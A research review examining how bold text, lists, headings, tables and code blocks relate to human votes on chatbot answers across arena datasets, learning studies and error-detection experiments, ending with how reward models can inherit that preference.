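The 1.93-point figure for lists and headings comes from a single count that also includes lines with bold text, so it can't show which of the three mattered. Showdown's single total for all Markdown is coarser still. Compar:IA and LMArena separate bold, headings and lists, but they count bulleted and numbered items together. If readers value numbered steps and are tired of bullets, the combined count wouldn't show the difference.

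The largest gap in this evidence concerns tables. Compar:IA, LMArena's style control and Liu's analysis have no variable for them, and in Showdown they could only contribute to the total. A preference for tables may therefore appear in these results as an effect of another feature, such as length or bold, if answers with tables also tend to be long or to have bold labels.

Caoui comes closest to filling the gap, with a separate variable for whether an answer contains a table. The study covers LMArena battles from mid-2024 and mid-2025 and allows people's preferences to vary with what they asked. It reports that bold text, tables and structured lists brought the largest gains in information-seeking and practical guidance. Because that finding groups tables with bold text and lists, it doesn't show how large the gain was for tables alone.

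Older data contained too few tables to support a precise estimate. Only 2% of the answers in Caoui's 2024 sample contained a table, so at most 4% of battles could have involved one. By mid-2025, 10% of answers contained a table. The share was between 30% and 40% for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, while Anthropic's models rarely used tables. Because table use is so concentrated in a few models, it is hard to tell whether raters prefer tables or the models that write them.

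## Whether formatting matters more for some tasks than others

Caoui found that formatting brought its largest gains in information-seeking and practical guidance. This sounds plausible, but it comes from one preliminary paper on LMArena votes. A search turned up no other study that directly compares these requests with technical tasks, and no experiment that varies the formatting of identical content for both. The closest thing to a second test, Zilinskas and colleagues' breakdown of the Compar:IA votes, gives the claim little support.

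### Bold text in advice, explanations and code

Zilinskas and colleagues sorted conversations into ten broad tasks using French keywords in the opening prompt, then repeated their formatting analysis within each task except "other". Explanation is the closest match to information-seeking. Advice and ideas both count as practical guidance here because Chatterji and colleagues include creative ideas in that category. Each percentage below is the difference in win odds per standard deviation, and parentheses mark estimates whose 95% interval includes zero.

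| Task | Closest group | Votes | Bold | Lists | Headings | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Information-seeking | 44,870 | +26.7% | +14.4% | +7.3% | (−1.0%) |
| Advice | Practical guidance | 2,618 | +38.9% | (−1.6%) | (−0.7%) | (−1.5%) |
| Ideas | Practical guidance | 4,408 | +19.1% | (+3.2%) | +13.3% | (+6.4%) |
| Code | Technical tasks | 9,749 | +28.1% | (+2.5%) | (+6.3%) | +13.1% |
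| Mathematics | Technical tasks | 1,472 | (+16.3%) | (+4.7%) | (+1.5%) | (+10.3%) |
| Writing | None | 12,587 | +15.1% | (+3.8%) | +9.6% | −6.1% |
| Summarisation | None | 2,943 | +34.7% | (+2.0%) | (+10.2%) | (−4.5%) |
| List or table | None | 2,956 | (+7.8%) | (−3.3%) | +16.9% | +16.8% |
| Translation | None | 2,451 | (−11.8%) | (+12.1%) | (+3.0%) | +23.2% |

Advice has the highest estimate for bold of any task, which fits the claim that formatting matters less in technical tasks. Code doesn't fit, because its estimate is slightly above the one for explanation when it should be clearly below. Ideas don't fit either, because their estimate is well below the one for code. When tasks are averaged within each group and weighted by votes, the estimate is about +26% for both practical guidance and technical tasks, compared with +26.7% for explanation.

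That near-perfect tie is partly luck, because the estimates are imprecise. The paper marks which intervals exclude zero but gives their limits only in its data files. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so scaling the interval for the whole sample gives rough ranges of about +14% to +69% for advice, +16% to +42% for code and +21% to +33% for explanation. The same rule correctly predicts which of the nine bold estimates have intervals that include zero, so it is probably not far off. The link could easily be as strong for advice as for code, or much stronger.

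Sorting the prompts by keyword adds to the uncertainty, because nobody has checked the rules against human judgement on this data and about a third of the prompts matched no task. The rules also apply in a fixed order, so a request to explain a Python error could count as explanation or as code, depending on which rule comes first. Such mistakes make groups look more alike than they are. If the true link were +30% for explanations and +10% for code, and a quarter of the prompts in each group belonged in the other, the measured figures would be about +25% and +15%, half the real gap. The similar results for code and explanation are therefore weak evidence that the two are really similar.

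The task analysis also does not control for answer length. In the full sample, adding length and language measures cut the estimate for bold nearly in half, and the reduction could be larger for some tasks than for others. The +38.9% estimate for advice may therefore partly reflect a preference for longer advice.

The analysis covers nine tasks and five features, including emoji, which makes 45 estimates. Seventeen of their intervals exclude zero. About two would do so by chance if no feature were linked to votes in any task, and Zilinskas and colleagues didn't adjust for this. They describe the split by task as exploratory and call for a validated way of classifying tasks.

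Caoui may still be right. Caoui's analysis includes tables, which Compar:IA's doesn't, and a preference for tables in comparisons and how-to answers could produce the LMArena result even if the effect of bold didn't vary by task. The voters and the models also differ. But for bold text in particular, the only support for the claim in the French votes is the figure for advice, which is based on 2,618 votes.

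### The answer changes with the feature

Having more code blocks is associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning in coding tasks but 6.1% lower odds in writing tasks. These opposite associations nearly cancel out across all votes, which may explain why the overall figure was only +0.8%. Someone who saw only that figure could wrongly conclude that voters don't care about code blocks.

The pattern makes practical sense, because a code block keeps a program's spacing intact and usually comes with a copy button, while in a letter or a poem it puts the text in a typewriter font inside a grey box. Translation had the highest figure, at +23.2%, perhaps because people also copy and paste translations elsewhere. That explanation is a guess, and the writing result is weak enough that it could be one of the few that arise by chance.

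Lists come closer to supporting the claim, at least for information-seeking. Their estimate is +14.4% for explanations and +2.5% for code. By the same rough scaling as before, a gap that size would be unusual if the true links were equal, but it is one of dozens of gaps a reader could pick out of the table. For advice, the estimate for lists is slightly negative, so different features support the two halves of the claim, bold for advice and lists for explanations.

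Headings are most strongly linked to perceived quality when people ask for a list or table (+16.9%) or for ideas (+13.3%). These answers often contain many separate items that a reader might want to jump between. For advice, the estimate is close to zero.

"Formatting" is therefore too broad a term for this question. A count that combines bold, lists, headings and code blocks could show a stronger preference in coding or in explanation depending on which elements were most common in the answers. For developers considering less formatting in technical answers, the Compar:IA figures at least suggest keeping code blocks.

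### Politics, law and education

Zilinskas and colleagues also split the votes by subject, using topic labels that a language model assigned. Subject differs from task, because a question about health can ask for a fact, advice or a summary of an article. This analysis limits the influence of battles with extreme differences in formatting, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the task table. Its estimate for bold across all subjects is +22.3%.

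Bold is positively linked to votes in all 14 subjects with at least 2,500 battles. The link is strongest in politics and government (+63.7%), followed by law (+43.9%), health (+36.0%), and personal development and career (+35.3%). It is close to the average in natural science and technology (+20.9%) and lower in business (+16.9%) and education (+15.0%).

The difficulty of checking answers doesn't fully explain this ranking. Laypeople can't easily verify a point of law or a diagnosis, but the arts, at +34.8%, are nearly level with health. Business answers are also hard for most people to check, yet their figure is among the lowest.

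Chance could also produce much of the spread. By the rough scaling used above, a subject with 2,500 votes whose true link equals the average could easily show anything from zero to +49%. Only politics falls outside that range. Subjects with more votes have narrower ranges, so some of the other differences may be real too, but the order in the middle of the list means very little.

PRISM allows a partial check on the +63.7% figure for politics, since about 30% of its conversations were about controversial topics that participants chose. Chen and colleagues tested whether lists and headings affected ratings more in these conversations than in unguided ones. The estimated effect was 0.54 rating points lower, but the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In conversations about the participant's values, the difference was almost the same, at −0.50. Both the PRISM result and the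 politics figure can be right, because controversial topics are not quite the same as politics and PRISM's measure isn't bold text alone. But the contrast between them makes it risky to build a theory on the politics figure.

The link with length, by contrast, varied between conversations. An extra standard deviation of answer length went with 1.68 more points on controversial topics than in unguided conversations, and the link grew by 1.38 points for each extra standard deviation of prompt length. People who write a long question seem to want a long answer. Chen and colleagues found no such pattern for lists and headings, but their interval for controversial topics runs from about −1.5 to +0.5 points. Since the average link is 1.93 points, it could still be much weaker on those topics. PRISM had no group of technical tasks, so it can't test the main claim.

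### Information-seeking on its own

Two other studies cover information-seeking but do not compare formatting's effect there with its effect in technical tasks. They can still show whether formatting and perceived quality are as strongly linked in information-seeking as the claim suggests.

In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave each of 937 US adults one of six topics, such as climate change, artificial sweeteners or motorway repairs. Participants had to question ChatGPT for at least five turns, as if preparing for a discussion with their neighbours, and then rated its responses on 12 seven-point scales covering qualities such as clarity, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers analysed the 747 conversations that they could retrieve and that stayed on topic.

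The number of formatting elements in the responses had no detectable link with perceived quality. The published coefficient, rounded to two decimals, is 0.00 per element. A conversation one standard deviation above the average had about 14 more elements per response. Those 14 elements would go with a difference of less than a tenth of a point on the 1-to-7 rating scale, or about 0.2 points at most after allowing for sampling error. The result therefore doesn't rule out a link as large as PRISM's, which was about 2% of its scale.

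The result rules out a large link between formatting and these ratings, but not a modest one. It may also understate how much formatting would affect people's choice between two answers, because each participant saw only one conversation and the average score was already 5.72 out of 7. The researchers assigned the topics at random but not the amount of formatting. For example, ChatGPT used less formatting on controversial topics, which the analysis had to adjust for.

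Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. They measured length and citations rather than formatting. Voters favoured longer answers much less for factual lookups, such as a date or a score, than across all requests. The coefficient for length was 0.156 for factual lookups and 0.334 overall. Answers to factual lookups were also shorter, averaging 168 words, compared with 393 for requests for analysis.

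This matters for the claim because information-seeking includes both lookups and explanations. Longer answers usually contain more formatting, so the preference for formatting may well weaken in lookups too. Compar:IA has no separate category for lookups, so some were probably classed as explanation or left unsorted. An average for all information-seeking could then hide a difference between lookups and explanations as large as the one between information-seeking and technical tasks.

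Miroyan and colleagues also show that better sorting is feasible. They had a language model label what each user wanted, and its labels agreed strongly with human labels in a test on 150 prompts in several languages. Applying the same method to the Compar:IA prompts would remove one of the main weaknesses in the task comparison.

### Single questions and longer conversations

The difference between short and long conversations is clearer than any difference between tasks. When people voted after a single question, an extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% when they voted after two or more questions. In an otherwise even match, those increases would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56.5% after a single question and to just under 52% after two or more.

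| Difference in win odds per standard deviation | One question | Two or more questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +30.1% | +7.4% |
| Headings | +11.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% |

After Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for the number of tests, the changes remained significant for every feature except lists. When the analysis also included length and language, the contrast for bold was similar, from +15.8% to +3.1%. The link with variety of vocabulary, which a voter can notice only by reading, changed little, from +16.2% to +13.7%.

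This looks like good evidence that formatting matters most when readers have little else to judge by. After several turns, a voter has seen whether each model follows instructions and how it responds to a correction, so bold text in the first answer may seem less important.

But users chose for themselves whether to continue a conversation. Only 11.3% of the votes came after a second question, and the users who asked one may have differed from the start. The answers they saw may have differed too. If one answer is plainly better organised than the other, many users will vote for it at once and leave. If the two seem equally good, users have more reason to ask another question before choosing. Presentation would then help to decide more of the votes cast after one question than of the later ones. The link between bold text and votes would be weaker in longer conversations even if continuing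 a conversation never changed anyone's taste.

People might also continue a conversation because of what they asked. Debugging a program takes several rounds, while a question about a film usually doesn't. Zilinskas and colleagues allowed the link between formatting and continuing to vary by subject, and the contrast for bold stayed the same. Subject is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the type of task, the user's goal or the quality of the first answers could still explain the contrast.

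Measurement may also contribute to the drop. The analysis adds up the formatting in all of a model's answers before the vote, so the same gap in bold could come from one heavily formatted answer or be spread over five, where it might be harder to notice. But lists and length are also totaled across turns, and their links with votes fell only slightly, so this is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

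An experiment could settle this by randomly adding or removing formatting and comparing the effect after one question with the effect after several. It would need to set the length of each conversation in advance so that users don't again choose for themselves how long to continue. The study by Xue and colleagues is consistent with the Compar:IA pattern, since it required at least five turns and found no detectable link with formatting, but it had no short conversations for comparison.

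### Differences between people

An apparent difference between tasks could come from differences between the people who ask about them. If programmers as a group dislike bold text, the link between formatting and perceived quality will look weaker for code, even if no programmer's taste changes between a coding question and a recipe. The Compar:IA data have no user identifiers, so researchers can't use them to separate the two possibilities.

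PRISM can partly separate differences between people from differences between conversations, because most participants had about six conversations each. Chen and colleagues estimated how much the link between ratings and the use of lists and headings varied between people, and between conversations by the same person. Nearly all of the variation they detected was between people. For length, the link with ratings varied as much between one person's conversations as it did between people. This suggests that a taste for lists may depend more on the person than on the conversation, although none of the conversations were specifically technical.

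Formatting raises ratings by 1.93 points on average, but the effect varies widely between people, with a standard deviation of 1.97 points. If tastes follow a bell curve, about one person in six rates formatted answers lower than plain ones. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 datasets without stable differences between people, and none showed evidence of such differences nearly as strong as the real data did. A second method that relies on fewer assumptions gave a much less precise estimate, with an interval that included no difference between people.

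Finding out which people dislike lists is much harder. When the researchers split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the person's taste for lists from each half, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.036. Their simulations show that six conversations would produce about this correlation even if people's tastes really differed. Adding personal weights for formatting and the other text features also did not improve predictions of which answers a person would prefer. A chatbot therefore could not reliably infer a user's taste for lists from a few ratings.

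In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) make a stronger claim about individual differences, concluding that the overall ranking of models is a poor guide for most users. They ranked models separately for each of 115 people who had cast at least 25 votes on LMArena. With the Bradley-Terry model, the average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one was 0.04.

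Most of that gap could be noise. The active users submitted 59 different prompts on average, and the rankings covered 20 models, so a typical model took part in about six of a user's battles, which is too few to show reliably how much that user likes it. When Gârbacea and colleagues used Elo ratings, a method from chess that updates scores gradually after each game, the average correlation on the same votes rose to 0.43. A finding that depends this much on the method is weak evidence about taste. Their comparison also didn't measure formatting, so even real disagreement about models might have nothing to do with bold text or lists.

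### Why technical tasks might differ

The most popular explanation for a weaker preference for formatting in technical tasks is that users can run the code. That makes sense for someone debugging their own software, as Goedecke argued. In an arena, it holds only if voters run the code before they vote, and the Compar:IA data don't record whether they do. If most voters only read the code, a coding answer is no easier to judge than any other.

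Citations are a useful comparison because checking one takes only a click and a little reading. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether cited pages supported the claims attached to them in about 800 conversations. Answers with more supporting citations won more often (coefficient 0.285), but so did answers with more irrelevant citations (0.273). Voters apparently seldom noticed the difference, so we shouldn't assume that they check something just because they can. The result is correlational, though, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other merits.

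This explanation could therefore hold for everyday use but not in arenas. It also fits the +28.1% for bold in code on Compar:IA, if few voters ran the code. A direct test would compare votes from people who ran the code with votes from people who didn't, ideally after assigning people to each group.

Another possibility is that technical users are more expert. Someone who knows the subject can judge an answer's content and needs fewer visual cues to find the important part. The closest evidence is a 2018 meta-analysis of studies on signalling by Schneider and colleagues, discussed by Zilinskas and colleagues, which didn't find that learners' prior knowledge changed how much such cues helped them. Those studies measured learning rather than votes, so experts might benefit from headings as much as beginners do and still be less impressed by them. But the result removes the simplest argument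 for the expertise explanation. Asking for code also doesn't make someone an expert, since many people without training now ask chatbots to write programs.

The third explanation is that technical answers already look alike. If two models both answer with a short introduction, a code block and a few comments, formatting is unlikely to decide the vote. Formatting would then matter less in technical battles even if voters' preferences were the same as in other battles.

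The claim that formatting matters more for some tasks can refer to the effect of each formatted phrase or to the effect of the typical difference in formatting between answers. Suppose each additional bold phrase raises an answer's odds of winning by 1% in every task. If advice answers typically differ by 20 bold phrases and coding answers by 5, the answer with more bold typically has 22% higher odds in advice and 5% higher odds in coding. A study that measures the effect of typical gaps within each task would find that bold matters about four times as much in advice, while one that measures the effect per phrase would find no difference. The effect of typical gaps is the relevant measure for a leaderboard, because it shows how far formatting can affect the results, while the effect per phrase is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to put one more phrase in bold.

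Counting the formatting in both answers to the same technical request is an easy way to measure how alike they are. The code-block result suggests that such answers aren't always formatted identically, because a feature that never differed between two answers couldn't be linked to votes. But a +13.1% link could appear even if most pairs of coding answers have the same number of blocks.

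## Whether formatting helps readers or only impresses them

A vote alone can't show whether formatting helped the voter or just looked good. Educational psychologists have for decades measured the benefits of headings and highlighting more directly, by testing what people learn from lessons and textbooks. Research on chatbot answers has relied more on asking people what they like.

### Two mechanisms and a wrong number

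Formatting can work as signalling, directing readers' attention to the important words. If bold text and headings mark the main points, readers should find those points sooner and remember them better.

Formatting can also make a text feel easier to read, and people may take that ease as a sign of quality. In studies of hard-to-read type, people spent longer on the text and thought they had learned less from it. Conversely, someone who reads a tidy chatbot answer without effort could conclude that it must be correct. An ugly layout wouldn't necessarily make people more careful, though, because there is little evidence that hard-to-read type leads to more analytical thinking.

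Both mechanisms predict that people will like the formatted rice answer when its storage time is right. Their predictions differ when it is wrong, as in the version that says **ten days** when the correct limit is four. If formatting works through attention, most readers will notice the number and remember it. This helps readers who know a little about storing food to catch the mistake, but it harms those who don't, because they will remember the wrong number better than they would have from plain prose. If formatting works through ease of reading, both groups will trust the answer more than if the same mistake appeared in a paragraph.

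Suppose people who know a little about food storage rate four versions of the answer out of 100. These ratings are invented to show the pattern each mechanism predicts.

| Version | If formatting directs attention | If formatting makes reading feel easy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, four days | 70 | 70 |
| Plain, ten days | 50 | 50 |
| Formatted, four days | 75 | 80 |
| Formatted, ten days | 40 | 60 |

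In the attention column, formatting widens the gap between the correct and wrong answers from 20 points to 35. In the other column, it adds 10 points to both, so the gap stays at 20. The correct answer gains from formatting in both columns, so researchers couldn't distinguish the mechanisms by testing only correct answers.

The position of the error matters too. An answer might correctly say **four days** in bold but tell the reader to cool the rice within eight hours instead of one. If bold directs attention, it draws readers to the correct number and away from the mistake. Ease of reading, by contrast, should raise trust about equally wherever the mistake is. The numbered list complicates this test because it makes each step easier to inspect, so it would be better to vary only the bold text.

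Formatting could also both help and impress readers in the same answer. A study that averaged over all readers might find no effect on error detection even if bold text helped informed readers spot errors and misled the rest.

### What headings and bold text do for learners

A 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider, Beege, Nebel and Rey combined 103 studies of signalling with 12,201 participants. Signals had positive effects on nearly every measure, according to Clearinghouse Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018), a German research summary for teachers. Each effect size below is the difference, in standard deviations, between the averages of learners with and without signals.

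| Measure | Effect of signals (g) |
|---|---|
| Recall of the material | 0.53 |
| Applying it to new problems | 0.33 |
| Recall, headings or bold words in text only | 0.71 |
| Applying it, headings or bold words in text only | 0.35 |
| Mental effort | 0.25 lower |
| Motivation | 0.13 higher |
| Learning time | 0.30 longer |
| Time spent looking at the marked passages | 0.39 longer |

An effect of 0.53 means that about 70% of the learners with signals recalled more than the average learner without them. For headings and bold words, the share is about 76%. The recall estimate for these text signals is based on 57 comparisons, but the estimate for applying the material is based on only nine.

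Learners looked longer at the marked passages, which supports the attention mechanism. They also spent longer on the material as a whole, so some of the gain in recall may come from extra study. That time may be worthwhile for a student preparing for a test, but someone who wants to know whether to throw out the rice would rather have a quick answer, and the recall results don't show that headings would help them get one faster.

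In one of the underlying experiments, Reisslein, Johnson and Reisslein gave 74 pupils aged 14 and 15 the same online lesson on electrical circuits. Half saw it in black and white, while the other half saw voltage in blue and current in red. The pupils who saw colours did better on the practice exercises and on a final test, which was in black and white for everyone. They also reported less mental effort and finished the exercises sooner, unlike the average learner in the meta-analysis.

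In mathematics, the estimated effects of signals were 0.08 for recall and −0.03 for applying the material, neither distinguishable from zero. Schneider and colleagues suggest this is because mathematics has little text to mark and very abstract content. That would fit with bold text helping less in some technical tasks, but each estimate comes from nine comparisons, and neither concerns programming.

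Findings also differ on who benefits. In Schneider and colleagues' data, signals improved recall for learners with little prior knowledge (0.42) and for those with more (0.67), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Richter, Scheiter and Eitel (2016), in *Data for meta-analysis*, found that signals mainly helped learners with little prior knowledge. They studied signals that connect text with pictures, such as matching colours, so their result may not apply to bold text in a chat window. It is still unclear whether experts need headings less than beginners do.

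These effects are hard to transfer from lessons to choosing between chatbot answers. A teacher marks what pupils should remember, but a chatbot may put a false claim in bold, and readers who remember it better are then worse off. Teaching materials can also mark only a few terms, whereas LMArena answers in mid-2025 averaged 18 bold passages. If bold works by making some words stand out from the rest, later bold passages probably add less than the first.

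The meta-analysis also covered a different outcome. The signals improved learners' test scores, whereas arena voters only say which answer is better. Readers therefore have a good reason to like headings, but the meta-analysis can't show that voters choose the answers whose headings help them.

### Mistakes that readers miss

Whether a tidy layout hides errors depends partly on how many errors people catch without one. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) planted errors in short prose answers and had 96 crowd workers rate them. One question was where to combine mountain hiking with visits to Malbec wineries. The correct answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina, while the flawed one recommended Penedès in Catalonia and praised its Malbec, which the region doesn't produce.

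Each worker rated one answer to each of ten questions, much as an ordinary user sees a single reply. Half of the answers came with a source link that workers could open. The links under wrong answers were broken or led to pages that didn't support those answers. Workers' confidence and satisfaction did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect answers. A missing or invalid source made no detectable difference either.

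The researchers conclude that users can't recognise factual errors, but their result for perceived correctness is less clear. The text reports no significant effect, but the paper's table gives a p-value of 0.014, below its threshold of 0.05. With 960 ratings, that p-value corresponds to only about half a percent of the variation in the ratings. If the workers could tell true answers from false ones, they could barely do so, even though the researchers had chosen errors they considered easy to detect.

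Errors also affected perceived correctness more on some questions than on others, so workers may have caught some mistakes and missed others. Workers who said they knew a topic weren't detectably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is limited evidence against the value of expertise, because people can feel familiar with wine without knowing where Malbec grows.

In a companion study, 27 workers were much better at noticing what an answer left out. On a question about how Watergate affected President Nixon's legacy, some answers covered both the damage and his later partial rehabilitation, while others covered only the damage. Workers' ratings of diversity and balance reflected the difference. Readers can sometimes recognise a one-sided answer from its wording, unlike a false claim about Catalan wine.

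Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, found a similar insensitivity among 160 workers. Their flawed answers contained factual errors, favoured one viewpoint or covered only part of the subject. Workers rated good and flawed answers significantly differently only when asked about accuracy. The flaws made no detectable difference to ratings of completeness, fairness or whether an answer was based on known facts. These workers were paying attention, since the researchers had discarded 113 of 273 submissions for failing attention checks.

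The answers in both studies were short pieces of prose, so formatting can't explain why people missed the errors. An experiment to test whether formatting hides mistakes would need errors that a fair share of readers catch in plain text. If almost nobody spots the Malbec error in a plain paragraph, a bulleted version can't lower the detection rate much.

In *Style over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji found that raters of deliberately flawed answers favoured those with factual errors over those that were too short or ungrammatical. *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that people may prefer an inaccurate answer if it is well articulated, sounds certain or is longer. Readers don't need to know the subject to see that an answer is short or clumsy. These findings make it plausible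 that layout could also outweigh accuracy, but length and grammar aren't formatting, and a very short answer may be less useful.

### Experiments with the same content

The 160-worker study also tested presentation directly. Most of its answers came with notes on the system's confidence and the answer's possible limitations. Some workers read these notes as sentences at the end of the answer, while others saw a bar chart, like a phone's signal strength display, and a warning box.

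With 64 workers in each group, the layout of the notes made no detectable difference to ratings of the answer, including its usefulness. It did affect how much workers felt the assistant had helped them see an answer's limitations. Both groups saw the same main text, so the experiment shows little about bold or lists within an answer. It does show that a more visual presentation doesn't always improve people's opinion of the content.

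Chevi and colleagues came closer to varying the style of the answer itself. Ten daily chatbot users in the UK, aged 20 to 30, used sliders to adjust nine features of style, such as friendliness, complexity and presentation, in answers to three questions. A language model had rewritten the same baseline answer in each style. The users moved one slider at a time and kept the version they liked best.

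The preferred styles varied with personality. More extraverted users, for example, favoured less complex language. Chevi and colleagues call the study preliminary. After filtering, only 162 of about 600 choices remained, and they came from very few people. The rewriting model could also have altered the content along with the style. The users only chose the versions they liked, so the experiment can't show whether those versions taught them more.

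The same paper includes an analysis of existing votes between answers that software rated as similar in meaning. In two of three datasets, a higher presentation score was associated with better odds of winning, by 16.0% in one and 23.7% in the other. The third showed no significant link. Matching answers by meaning removes some differences in content, but not necessarily the important ones. Two rice answers that differ only in saying "four" or "ten" would probably count as nearly identical.

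The experiments with fixed or nearly fixed content measured quite different things:

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reisslein and colleagues | Colours in an electricity lesson | Test scores, mental effort, time | Better scores, less effort and less time with colour |
| Łajewska and colleagues, 160 workers | Notes as sentences or as visuals | Ratings of the answer | No detectable difference |
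| Chevi and colleagues | Nine features of writing style | Preference | Depended partly on personality |
| *Writing Better Software Explanations* | How an explanation presented the same content | Users' judgements | Users favoured steps, brevity and readability |

Only the electricity lesson study tested whether people performed better, and it included no planted mistakes. The 160-worker study planted mistakes but varied the layout of the notes rather than the answers. Testing the rice example would require one experiment that varies both whether the number is correct and whether the answer is formatted.

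Such an experiment wouldn't be very large. If 30% of readers catch the wrong number in plain prose, researchers would need about 290 people for each layout of the wrong answer to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 20% with formatting. They would need more to compare informed readers with beginners. They could first ask readers for a vote and a confidence rating, then test their recall a day later. Higher confidence in both right and wrong answers would suggest that formatting works by making text easier to read, while better recall of the bold number would suggest that it works by directing attention.

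Arenas could run a version of this with their own voters. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that arenas also record, with users' consent, how long people look at each answer or how they scroll. Looking times would help with a weakness of the conversation-length results, since the number of questions someone asks doesn't show how carefully they read.

### What finance professionals and caregivers want

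Finance professionals took an interest in the formatting of AI-written briefs in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026), which suggests that formatting doesn't only impress people who can't judge the content. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, collected 3,853 critiques from 411 professionals on briefs about publicly traded companies. The professionals compared three briefs at a time, with headings, lists and tables intact. They voted separately on content, formatting and overall quality, then explained what they liked and what would improve their favourite.

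The professionals often commented on section headings, summaries, tables and length, as well as the coverage and depth of the content. Their interest in tables makes sense, since tables help readers compare a company's figures over several years. Another common theme was that emoji don't belong in business documents.

Still, these are preferences, and professionals may ask for headings because reports in their field usually have them. Ling and colleagues call their participants semi-experts because their experience didn't always match the subject of a brief. The researchers also designed the questions to take less than five minutes for each set of three briefs, which is too little time to check many figures. So the study shows that people with relevant knowledge care about structure, but it doesn't show that they would catch a mistake in a well-structured brief.

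A language model later revised the briefs using either the written critiques or the votes alone. Another 100 professionals, who didn't know which briefs had been revised, rated the revisions above the best of the originals. The revisions added finance-specific material and removed irrelevant passages, so the higher ratings can't be credited to layout.

In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* by Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), 191 caregivers in the United States rated 1,146 chatbot answers about common childhood infections. Each caregiver read two answers, in different styles, to each of three questions. They often called the answers "too long" and asked for concise advice they could act on.

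The ratings suggest that readers objected to breadth more than to detail. Overall satisfaction was most strongly linked with usefulness (odds ratio 2.53, where 1 would mean no link), followed by thoroughness (2.15). Comprehensiveness, meaning how many aspects of the subject an answer covered, had an odds ratio of only 1.05 (interval 0.82 to 1.33). A caregiver who wants to know whether a child's fever needs a doctor may want detail about fever but not about everything else that infections can do. These links are correlational, and someone pleased with an answer may have rated it highly on several qualities at once.

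The complaint about length seems to conflict with LMArena's votes, where longer answers tend to win, but the readers' situations differ. A person with a sick child has to make a decision, while an arena visitor may be comparing answers out of curiosity. The visitor also sees the longer answer next to a shorter one that might lack something, which makes the extra details easier to appreciate.

For the caregiver study, Huang and colleagues had planned to ask about style and formatting separately from readability. They merged the two after finding that the ratings in a 40-participant pilot were strongly correlated and that the definitions overlapped. People may judge a layout largely by how easily they can read the text, or they may just give similar scores to questions that sound alike.

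The professionals and the caregivers may both want to find what they need without reading everything. Headings help a busy analyst get around a long document, and a summary can save them from reading all of it. For a caregiver, the simplest way to make the advice easy to find may be to leave the rest out. Adding eight headings to an overlong medical answer would make it easier to navigate, but it would still be too long.

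### Why better-rated models use more formatting

Across the 116 models in Compar:IA's data, Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between a model's rating and its average use of bold, lists and headings. People who think formatting helps readers and people who think it only impresses them could both cite this result. The correlation compares whole models, so it doesn't show how much an extra heading changes an answer's chance of winning a vote.

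Better models may organise their answers better, or voters may reward formatting for its own sake. A simple formula shows that either explanation can produce the same correlation:

$$R = Q + bF$$

Here *R* is a model's rating, *Q* is the quality of its answers apart from any appeal of their looks, and *F* is its use of formatting. The number *b* is how much voters reward formatting for its own sake. If *Q* and *F* vary equally between models, each measured in standard deviations, all three of these cases give a correlation of 0.60 between *R* and *F*:

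| Correlation between quality and formatting | Reward for formatting itself (*b*) | Correlation between rating and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first row, voters don't care about formatting. In the last, formatting has nothing to do with quality, and the correlation comes entirely from voters' taste. The 0.60 correlation fits every row equally well. Even in the first row, formatting might not help readers, because developers who build better models might also happen to train them to use more bold.

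Zilinskas and colleagues found that the correlation fell to 0.46 after they adjusted the ratings for formatting. This adjustment may not fully separate quality from bias. Voters may also like things that accompany formatting, such as length or tables, and the appeal of any that the adjustment left out would remain in the adjusted ratings. The adjustment may also have removed some real quality.

Comparing stronger and weaker models doesn't settle the question either. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 20.3% higher win odds among the lowest-rated models, 12.2% in the middle group and 13.5% among the highest-rated. Voters may rely more on looks when neither answer is very good, or weaker models may organise their answers well only some of the time and tend to use bold text when they do. Zilinskas and colleagues also formed these groups from the same votes, so the groups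 already reflect whatever voters like.

To find out which row of the table is closest to the truth, researchers would need to measure *Q* without using votes. They could convert a sample of each model's answers to plain text and have specialists check the answers for errors and omissions.

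## How training and AI judges can amplify the preference

Specialists can check a sample of answers, but training a chatbot can take hundreds of thousands of judgements, so developers use scores from a reward model trained on earlier votes instead of collecting new ones. If those votes slightly favour formatting, the reward model can learn that preference, and a chatbot trained on its scores may end up using far more formatting than voters wanted.

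### From votes to a score

In each comparison that a reward model learns from, a voter with a request *x* chose one answer, *y*<sub>w</sub>, over another, *y*<sub>l</sub>. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the first answer wins, as the Bradley-Terry model does with the strengths of two chatbots. If the model scores both answers equally, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the model scores the winner one point higher, and rises to 1.31 if it scores the winner one point lower.

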